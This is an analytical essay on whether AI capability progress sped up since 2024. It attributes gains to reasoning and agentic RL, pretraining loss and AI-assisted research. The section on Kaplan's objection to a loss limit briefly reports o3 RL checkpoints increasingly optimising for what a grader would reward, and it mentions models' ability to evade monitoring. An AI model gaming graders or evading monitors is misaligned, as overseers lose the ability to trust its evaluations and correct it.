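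Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability instead of relying on a single break date. It fitted each curve to earlier models and tested how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On individual measures, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well.

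Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have made much difference to researchers, so the tools can't explain the 2024 acceleration. Within the same few months, developers expanded RL, spent more inference compute and released models that write out their reasoning. Timing therefore can't show how much each change contributed, and Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate it.

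The ECI record rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, with no further bend when agentic RL became prominent in early 2025. Agentic RL therefore probably didn't cause the original acceleration, and it didn't add a second one of similar size to the overall record. It could still have contributed a good deal. If gains from single-turn reasoning RL were shrinking during 2025, agentic RL may have kept the record rising at the same rate.

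### Whether Anthropic sped up a year later

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, argued in November 2026 that the earlier break in the industry-wide trend reflected a change at OpenAI. On this account, the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, and its models then led the field for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning RL was responsible both times, reaching Anthropic later.

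Epoch AI's September data allow a rough check. The table gives the average pace between pairs of releases. It leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer.

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), 126.2 | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024), 142.7 | GPT-5 (August 2025), 150.0 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), 150.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), 161.1 | 12.0 |
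| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), 126.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), 146.9 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), 146.9 | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), 161.6 | 18.0 |

Events happened in the order nostalgebraist describes, but the doublings are less clear. OpenAI's largest change was a jump of 13.6 points in its best score between August and December 2024, more than it gained in the year after GPT-5. Its slope before the jump depends heavily on the starting date, because GPT-4 was a large step up from GPT-3.5.

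Anthropic's later slope is 1.4 times its earlier one if the comparison ends with Opus 5. The ratio is 1.3 if it ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 1.7 if it ends with Claude Fable 5, which came out twelve days later and scored almost five points higher. Each score has an error of two or three points, so we can't confidently choose between these ratios.

Anthropic had also adopted reasoning RL well before late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model in Epoch AI's reasoning category, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points above the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months earlier. That looks like a smaller version of OpenAI's jump. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's scores rose at a rate of only about 9 points a year.

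So if RL caused the faster growth that began in late 2025, Anthropic must have changed something about its RL training after introducing it. It may have used much more RL, as nostalgebraist's phrase "large-scale" suggests, or moved more of its RL to long tasks with tools. A move to long tasks with tools would mean that agentic RL caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, but the ECI scores are equally consistent with Anthropic simply using more RL.

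### Whether AI help with research caused the second break

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's own models began to speed up its research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 investigating this. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and included models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

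METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part when it began. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted.

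Part of the apparent change in pace could be a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone fit such a jump with no change in slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.6 times steeper also fit the scores well. On that reading, progress sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

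*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping if it caused the doubling. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in compute. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

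Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of discovery varies with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she raises the current requirement to about ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

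The agreement between ten and twelve is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, and informal self-reports are a weak check on it. The argument about harder ideas is more useful because it implies that something must keep growing to sustain a faster pace. Cotra thinks AI labour plays this role at Anthropic. But OpenAI's faster pace after o1 lasted through 2025, when AI help was much weaker, so something else must have sustained it. A growing RL budget could have done so at both companies.

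RL budgets can't keep growing so quickly once they make up a large share of training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision of its data, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. dprkay thinks RL's share may already be too large to double again. If Anthropic's models keep improving at the same pace after its RL budget stops growing faster than the rest of its training compute, nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less plausible.

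One could also check whether other companies with good coding agents sped up at the same time. OpenAI's standard releases did not, at least up to July 2026. But with its Pro versions included, the best score rose at 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, and the data end before the GPT-6 models. Several improvements can also arrive at once without AI help. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to two years of ordinary research reaching a single model, though that fall has no matching break in the ECI.

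### Long tasks and single answers

If agentic RL had driven progress since 2025, models should have improved more on long tasks with tools than on questions with a single answer. The table compares general capability, measured by the ECI, with METR's time horizons. The horizons come from METR's original task suite, where some models ran at a lower reasoning setting than in the ECI.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
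|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 22 min | 12–41 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 30 min | 14–59 min |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 39 min | 18–84 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 91 min | 46–163 min |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 143.0 | 86 min | 45–147 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 145.8 | 39 min | 19–70 min |

Claude Opus 4 and o1 have nearly the same ECI score, but Opus 4's horizon is more than twice as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three points above o1 on the ECI with no gain in horizon. General scores had therefore stopped closely tracking long-task performance by mid-2025, soon after agentic RL became prominent. More agentic training at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google could explain this pattern, but so could a greater emphasis on code at any stage of training. The intervals are also wide enough for chance to account for some of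 it.

Anthropic's progress on long tasks also began before its reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6 minutes in February 2024, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 107 days, compared with a historical average of around 210 days given by Greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. On this measure, Anthropic sped up in 2024, a year before the change that nostalgebraist identifies in the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reason at length before answering, but its training may still have included RL on code.

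Greenblatt had thought much larger RL runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024, about every 135 days compared with 185, but there was no very large jump of the kind some people expected from scaling up RL.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which tasks METR uses. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At that rate, doublings are about twice as frequent as before 2024, whereas Epoch AI found a 40% increase in pace in the older data.

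The long-task tests are less useful for the most recent models, because the best scores on SWE-bench Verified are close to the maximum and METR's older task suite can't reliably measure the longest horizons. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, as of 6 October 2026 METR's public data file showed no update since 8 May. Horizons for computer use remain far shorter than those for software, but they could still be growing rapidly.

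Agentic RL alone does not easily explain the trend in the mathematics index. The index consists of problems with a definite final answer, such as those from AIME, a mathematics competition, and progress on it sped up along with growth in the time horizon. Both measures cover subjects where a program can check the result. RL on checkable tasks therefore fits the pattern better than agentic RL specifically, because single-turn training covers the mathematics and could also have improved the coding.

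WeirdML V2, the one measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no speed-up, also involves writing code that a program can score. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains from RL are partly specific to the settings in which developers train their models, and benchmarks that resemble those settings overstate how much general ability has accelerated. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the same speed-up could have occurred without being clear in the data.

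## What published pretraining losses show

Pretraining loss reflects only the base model, while benchmark scores reflect every stage of training. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although he acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. These figures let us compare pretraining with everything that follows it: SFT, both kinds of RL, and longer reasoning at run time.

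### OpenAI's figures

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), which summarizes Pachocki's article. OpenAI's models went below 0.8 in 2026, and Pachocki credits a model at about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) points out that he doesn't name that model.

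OpenAI measures these losses on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains why. Models trained on much of the internet have often seen public test questions, or close variants of them, so a better score may only reflect memorisation, a problem that private code largely avoids.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. If a model gives a token a probability of p, an ideal compression program can store it in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.02 takes 5.6. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token, dividing them by ln 2 gives an average of 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5, 1.31 for GPT-4 and 1.10 for the model with a loss of 0.76. A million tokens of OpenAI's code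 would then compress to about 179, 164 and 137 kilobytes, respectively.

Pachocki argues that later methods mostly draw on the intelligence this compressor provides. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Aubard notes that this range is an extrapolation and that Pachocki does not know which capabilities might appear there. Pachocki also recognises that the measure leaves out what a model gains by reasoning at run time, since writing a chain of thought does not lower its perplexity.

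### The same loss with very different scores

The most useful comparison is between GPT-4o and o3, because their losses are almost identical. The table's losses and its scores on Anthropic's AECI come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
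| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, but its base model is hardly any better at predicting code. Epoch AI's own index shows a similar gap of 18 points between the two models, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how much the small difference in loss could matter. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 larger than GPT-4o and did not train it to reason at length. Its loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher, or about 0.36 points for each 0.001 of loss. At that rate, o3's advantage of 0.002 would account for 0.7 points, and about 21 of the 22 points would need another explanation. Even 0.7 may be too high, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and probably benefited from better post-training too. The rate comes from only two models, but it would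 have to be about thirty times higher for the difference in loss to explain the whole gain.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. That is likely, but the losses show only that the gain came after pretraining. o3 also uses far more inference compute than GPT-4o, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the AECI results come from different evaluation settings. Some of the 22 points therefore reflect the extra inference compute. RL trained o3 to use that compute well, so we can't neatly separate their contributions.

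Of the 22 points, 15.5 came with o1, which OpenAI released before the first clear cases of agentic RL. If o1 had no agentic training, agentic RL could have added at most roughly the remaining 6.5 points, or 30% of the gain. On Epoch AI's index, the equivalent figure is 4.4 of 18 points, or 24%. The true contribution could be much smaller, since OpenAI may also have given o3 more single-turn training. However, METR's time horizon more than doubled between o1 and o3, so agentic RL may have mattered more on long tasks.

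Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. (Claude 3.6 is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 is harder to attribute to inference compute, because neither model reasoned at length before answering. The 7-point gain came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Kaplan concludes more generally that large-scale RL greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

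None of this refutes Pachocki's thesis. If RL draws out abilities that a base model already has, two models with the same base can score very differently even though both rely on pretraining for those abilities. Testing the thesis would require applying o3's later training to a weaker base model, such as GPT-3.5's, and measuring how much of the gain remained. The comparison does show that a developer can make a lot of progress over a year without improving the base model's loss.

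### Flat until 2026, then a steep fall

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was close to GPT-4's. Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved by roughly 26 points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. The difference is approximate because the two scores come from different editions of the index. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

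That conclusion may give pretraining research too little credit. Suppose OpenAI found a way to reach a loss of 0.90 with a tenth of the compute. It could have used the saved compute to train a larger model with a lower loss, or it could have trained a small model with the same loss and sold it at a low price. The second choice leaves the loss flat but reduces the compute needed for each RL attempt and each reasoning token. OpenAI did sell GPT-4o at a much lower price than GPT-4. Better pretraining could therefore have made the later RL practical without visibly changing the loss curve. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether this happened.

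The loss began to fall faster with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted OpenAI's losses by release date with two straight lines that meet at a break, much as Epoch AI did for the ECI. In their fit, which excludes an unreleased internal model, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, a drop that would take more than five years at the earlier rate.

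Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide because the earlier slope, which is the denominator of the ratio, is very small. If the later slope stayed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 would give almost ten. The earlier improvement was also uneven, with the fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounting for most of the improvement before 2026. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year and only a few models.

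Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Each company tests on its own code, so the slopes of their losses are more informative than the levels. METR suggests that part of the difference between the companies comes from the earlier period, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. OpenAI's flat period was therefore not typical of the industry. Anthropic's progress before 2026 came partly from better base models, though its three Sonnet models show that it could also improve without them.

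### Whether the fall is a measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models may have improved more on code than on other text. Ivanov replies that losses on code and on other text correlate strongly in open models. That result is based on nine datasets, all from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

This reply helps but doesn't settle the matter. Ivanov's 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. Size alone would produce a strong correlation across the sample, even if one company had changed its mix of code and prose between models. Some correlations between individual datasets were also weaker. Checking OpenAI's own models would require their losses on prose as well as code.

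Ord's objection applies mainly to the fall in loss in 2026. If OpenAI was adding more code to its training data before then, the loss on code should have fallen more than the loss on other text, but it stayed almost flat. In that case, correcting for the emphasis on code would make the earlier base models look even less improved. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 would still hold after the correction, because their losses on code are nearly equal.

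Ord also worries more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes its held-out set as small. A small set makes each model's loss uncertain. The differences between models are less uncertain, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually difficult file raises all their losses.

The change of tokenizer is more of a problem for the early part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it can encode some text in fewer of them. If it needs 5% fewer for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's total loss on that code would be spread over fewer tokens, and its average would rise from 0.91 to 0.958. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054 instead of 0.006. If OpenAI didn't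 correct for the switch, the flat part of the curve could hide real progress between the two models.

However, the tokenizer can't explain why GPT-4o and o3 have such different scores at the same loss, because both use o200k. It could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched again, this time to a tokenizer that splits code into more tokens.

The measurements may also be accurate without representing a lasting change of pace. gw thinks a single model incorporated two years of ordinary research at once. The average over the whole period partly supports this. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching 0.76 by November 2026, which is only twice METR's earlier rate.

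GPT-4.5 is further evidence of delayed catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.5 had a similar log-perplexity to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. So the first part of the 2026 fall in loss only returned OpenAI's standard models to a level the company had already reached with a larger model. If GPT-5.2's loss was about 0.90, this part accounts for roughly 0.02 of the 0.14 fall to 0.76.

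The remaining 0.12 is new progress. The loss improved at GPT-5.3, was lower again by GPT-6.2, and is lower still in the unreleased internal model. Delayed research could also have produced gains over several models, but it would eventually run out. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate. The next few models should therefore show whether the faster pace has lasted.

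### Why the ECI has no matching break

OpenAI's standard models gained 11.5 ECI points a year from o1 to GPT-5, while the loss was flat, and 12.0 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a period that includes the first months of the fall in loss. METR found no matching change in the trend of either the ECI or its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index. If lower loss makes models more capable, a fall this steep might be expected to speed up progress on benchmarks.

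Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well the base model predicts the next token and in how effectively they use multiple output tokens. Using output tokens more effectively can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so they capture this improvement, while log-perplexity does not.

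For example, suppose the index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, lower loss contributes 1 point and better use of output tokens contributes 13. In the second, they contribute 8 and 6 points respectively. The loss curve bends sharply between the two years, but the index continues in a straight line. The researchers suggest that the balance between these two factors has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

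The explanation fits o1 and o3, which gained so much at a constant loss. But it requires the gains from using output tokens to have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall, and by a similar amount. That would be quite a coincidence unless the two were connected, for example because OpenAI moved researchers or computing power from post-training to pretraining. The researchers published the idea as a note, a format METR uses for unfinished work and reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

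This explanation could be tested by preventing models from writing out their reasoning. Without a chain of thought, models can't gain much from using output tokens well, so their scores should track pretraining loss, staying nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then rising quickly. If the scores instead began rising faster in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, that would be evidence against the explanation.

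The scales may also explain the mismatch. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. ECI units are arbitrary too, so equal reductions in loss need not produce equal gains in score.

If METR's explanation is correct, post-training would have supplied most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 but a smaller share in 2026, when agentic training was already well established. The overall pace would have stayed the same because pretraining contributed more. This would count against the idea that progress came to depend more and more on RL alone. Agentic RL could still be important, since a better base model may allow an agent to learn longer tasks.

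### Kaplan's objection to a limit on loss

Pachocki published the losses to support his proposal that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they have made enough progress in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

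Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from RL. Developers can also change the figure through their choice of training data or test format. For instance, a company could leave out training material that resembles its test code and record a higher loss for a model that is just as capable. This makes small changes in any published curve hard to interpret, even if nobody intends to mislead.

His third concern is that a limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which may be more dangerous. The o3 experiments described earlier give this worry some support, because the later checkpoints from one RL run depended more on what they believed a grader would reward. Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage. Lorica also mentions Anthropic's concern that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

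Developers would respond this way only if RL could still produce large gains from a base model that was no longer improving. OpenAI's record suggests that it can, at least for a while, since its models improved quickly throughout 2025 at an almost constant loss. Ivanov estimates that open models also improved at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the open frontier. Neither case shows how long such gains could continue. OpenAI returned to improving its base models in 2026, perhaps because RL on the old ones was becoming less productive, or because its pretraining research had succeeded.

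Kaplan would instead track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Capability measurements would reflect gains from any kind of training, including agentic RL, but would not show which kind produced them.

### Where agentic RL could be hidden

Pretraining loss can't distinguish the effects of single-turn reasoning RL from those of agentic RL, because developers apply both after the base model is finished. Suppose two companies start from the same base model. One trains it only on mathematics problems and the other only on repairing software, and each model gains 20 points. Their published pretraining losses would still be identical. The flat period at OpenAI is therefore strong evidence that post-training and run-time reasoning together were important, but very weak evidence for agentic training in particular.

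Agentic RL could also affect loss indirectly, because developers may now include agent trajectories in their pretraining data. For example, an agent trained with RL might try to repair a million bugs, and the developer could add the attempts that passed their tests to the next model's training text. A base model trained on this text might predict OpenAI's code better, and its loss would fall before it had received any RL of its own. The improvement would look like a gain from pretraining, even though it began with agentic RL on an earlier model.

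AI help with research could have a similar effect. If coding agents helped OpenAI's researchers find better pretraining methods, some of the drop in pretraining loss in 2026 depended on how developers had trained those agents. Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the next round of such discoveries.

Both effects would make agentic RL look less important than it was, mainly in 2026. They matter much less for the years when OpenAI's loss was flat, because there was little pretraining improvement to misattribute. To measure the effect of agent trajectories, a developer would need to train two base models identically, except for leaving the trajectories out of one, and publish both losses. It would also need to compare the models after identical RL, since trajectories may teach a model to act without making it much better at predicting ordinary code.

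## Statistical estimates of the gains made after pretraining

GPT-4o and o3 match in loss, so comparing them isolates what came after pretraining, but only for one pair of models from one company. A regression can estimate an average rate across many models. However, it needs the loss of every base model, which outsiders can measure only when the developer releases that model.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

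In November 2026 Ivanov, then at the research group Aether, ran such a regression on open models. He took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and a public base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. This gave him 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. One can write his equation as

ECI = a + b·L + c·t + e

where L is the base model's log-perplexity, t the finished model's release date in years, and e the error. The coefficient b should be negative, since a lower loss goes with a higher score.

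The coefficient c measures progress at a fixed perplexity. If two models came out a year apart but their base models predict text equally well, the terms a and b·L are the same for both, so their expected scores differ by c. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

Over the same period the best score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year, so the share is

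6.9 / 13.3 = 0.52

Ivanov's final interval for this share is 35% to 75%, which accounts for uncertainty in the frontier rate. If the frontier rate were exactly 13.3 points a year, the interval would be 36% to 68%. Subtracting 6.9 from 13.3 leaves 6.4 points a year, which would correspond to better base models. This subtraction is rough because the 13.3 describes only record-setting models and the 6.9 describes all 19 models.

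Every model in the sample already reasoned before answering, so the 6.9 points exclude the initial gain from switching to reasoning models. They cover only later improvements, from the years in which agentic RL became prominent. If agentic RL had produced all of these later improvements, it would account for about half of the progress of open models. Its real share is probably well below that, because several other things also improved over time.

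### What the date term contains

Ivanov's equation has no separate term for anything that happens after pretraining, so the date has to stand in for all of it:

- single-turn reasoning RL
- agentic RL
- distillation from stronger models
- better examples for supervised fine-tuning
- longer reasoning at run time

Longer reasoning alone could raise scores considerably. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 on Epoch AI's index, and the version that replies directly scored 139.0. The 5.8-point gap, which combines the effects of longer reasoning and the training for it, equals about ten months of progress at Ivanov's rate. If open models released in 2026 reason for longer than those of early 2025, some of the 6.9 points come from computation at run time.

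Distillation also complicates the estimate. If developers of open models fine-tune on the outputs of closed ones, the date coefficient partly measures how quickly the closed models improved.

The 52% figure is not a strict ceiling on what post-training contributed, because some errors lower the estimate. Developers that build better base models probably also do better post-training. Where the two go together, the regression can't separate their effects, and b, the coefficient on perplexity, includes part of the effect of post-training. Agent trajectories in the pretraining data have a similar effect if they reduce the loss.

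The equation also assumes that a year of progress after pretraining adds the same 6.9 points to every model, however good its base. If RL works better on stronger base models, the 6.9 is an average for the bases in this sample and is weak evidence about much stronger ones. Ivanov is unsure that the trend would hold for closed models, especially if developers agreed to cap perplexity and could improve models only through post-training and run-time compute. Simple variations in method barely changed his result. Restricting the sample to one lab's models could change it more, though 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

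OpenAI's record suggests a higher rate. From o1 to GPT-5, its standard models gained 11.5 ECI points a year at an almost constant loss, and that rate is well above the top of Ivanov's interval. OpenAI may have spent more on RL than the developers of open models could, or done it better. It may also have had easier gains available because it started earlier. Whatever the reason, half is too low an estimate for OpenAI in 2025.

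Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed the performance of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 on training compute, with further terms for release date and developer. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Away from the frontier, developers' own techniques and progress shared across the industry mattered much more, and substantially reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

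This result is compatible with Ivanov's because the two regressions measure different things. Mertens and colleagues ask whether leading developers are ahead because of secret methods or because of scale. If these developers all adopt reasoning RL within a few months, models of the same date share the benefit, and it mostly disappears from a comparison between developers. A figure for training compute also doesn't show what the training consisted of.

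### The step to reasoning models, measured in compute

Ivanov's sample begins after the step to reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure that step in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They asked how much more pretraining compute the older kind of model would have needed to match the newer kind, a ratio known as the compute-equivalent gain:

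gain = C* / C

Here C is the pretraining compute of the non-reasoning model. To find C*, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against pretraining compute. C* is the pretraining compute at which that curve reaches the reasoning model's score.

Suppose that in a model family each tenfold increase in pretraining compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4. A model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations gets half the questions right, which is odds of 1 to 1. Its reasoning version gets 80% right, or 4 to 1. Reaching those odds by pretraining alone would take 10²⁶ operations, so the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

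The estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If a tenfold increase in compute only doubled the odds, the same improvement from 50% to 80% would take two such increases, so the gain would be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute.

Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by comparing GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, with o1 at high reasoning effort. They repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, and the OpenAI estimates are broadly similar. Developers probably got these large improvements with less than 20% more training compute than the non-reasoning models took.

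On other tests the gain was close to 1, where 1 means no improvement. Reasoning models did little better on GeoBench, in which models must identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Reasoning had essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, while scores on most of the rest improved by more than 5 percentage points.

Ho and Berg suspect that how easily answers can be checked explains much of this pattern. But the pattern has exceptions, since reasoning models also did better on some visual tests and on one test with open-ended answers.

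The tenfold figure can be treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Newer models in a family benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute. A curve that ignores this overstates the effect of compute, and so underestimates C* and the gain. The pairs are also guesses, and o3, for instance, may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The pairs could not be checked against *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* or the published losses, which had not yet appeared.

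*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects more fundamentally that the benefits of RL with checkable rewards are important but can't really count as efficiency gains. This objection is strongest where no non-reasoning model comes near the score. There, C* is far beyond the compute used for any existing model, and Ho and Berg accept that the world may not have enough text for such a pretraining run. The idea of equivalent compute makes more sense on GPQA Diamond, where larger non-reasoning models do score higher.

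The tenfold gain is also very weak evidence about agents. All three tests behind it consist of questions with a single final answer, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the first full reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure estimates the combined effect of single-turn reasoning and longer thinking.

### Better answers at the same length

Researchers can roughly separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking off. Ho and Berg assumed that the model was Claude 3.6 with reasoning training added. They divided the compute-equivalent gain with thinking switched on by the gain with it switched off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the contributions multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a gain of about 3.2 times from each.

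Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.6, which gives it more room to reason in its visible answer. Its results in this mode, which many people take as proof that RL makes the model itself better, may therefore partly reflect its longer answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* uses the same data to compare the two models at equal length.

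Ord plotted each model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The results for Claude 3.7 at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, and Claude 3.6 sits slightly below it. The vertical distance from Claude 3.6 to the line is the improvement at equal length, which Ord attributes to RL. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
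|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
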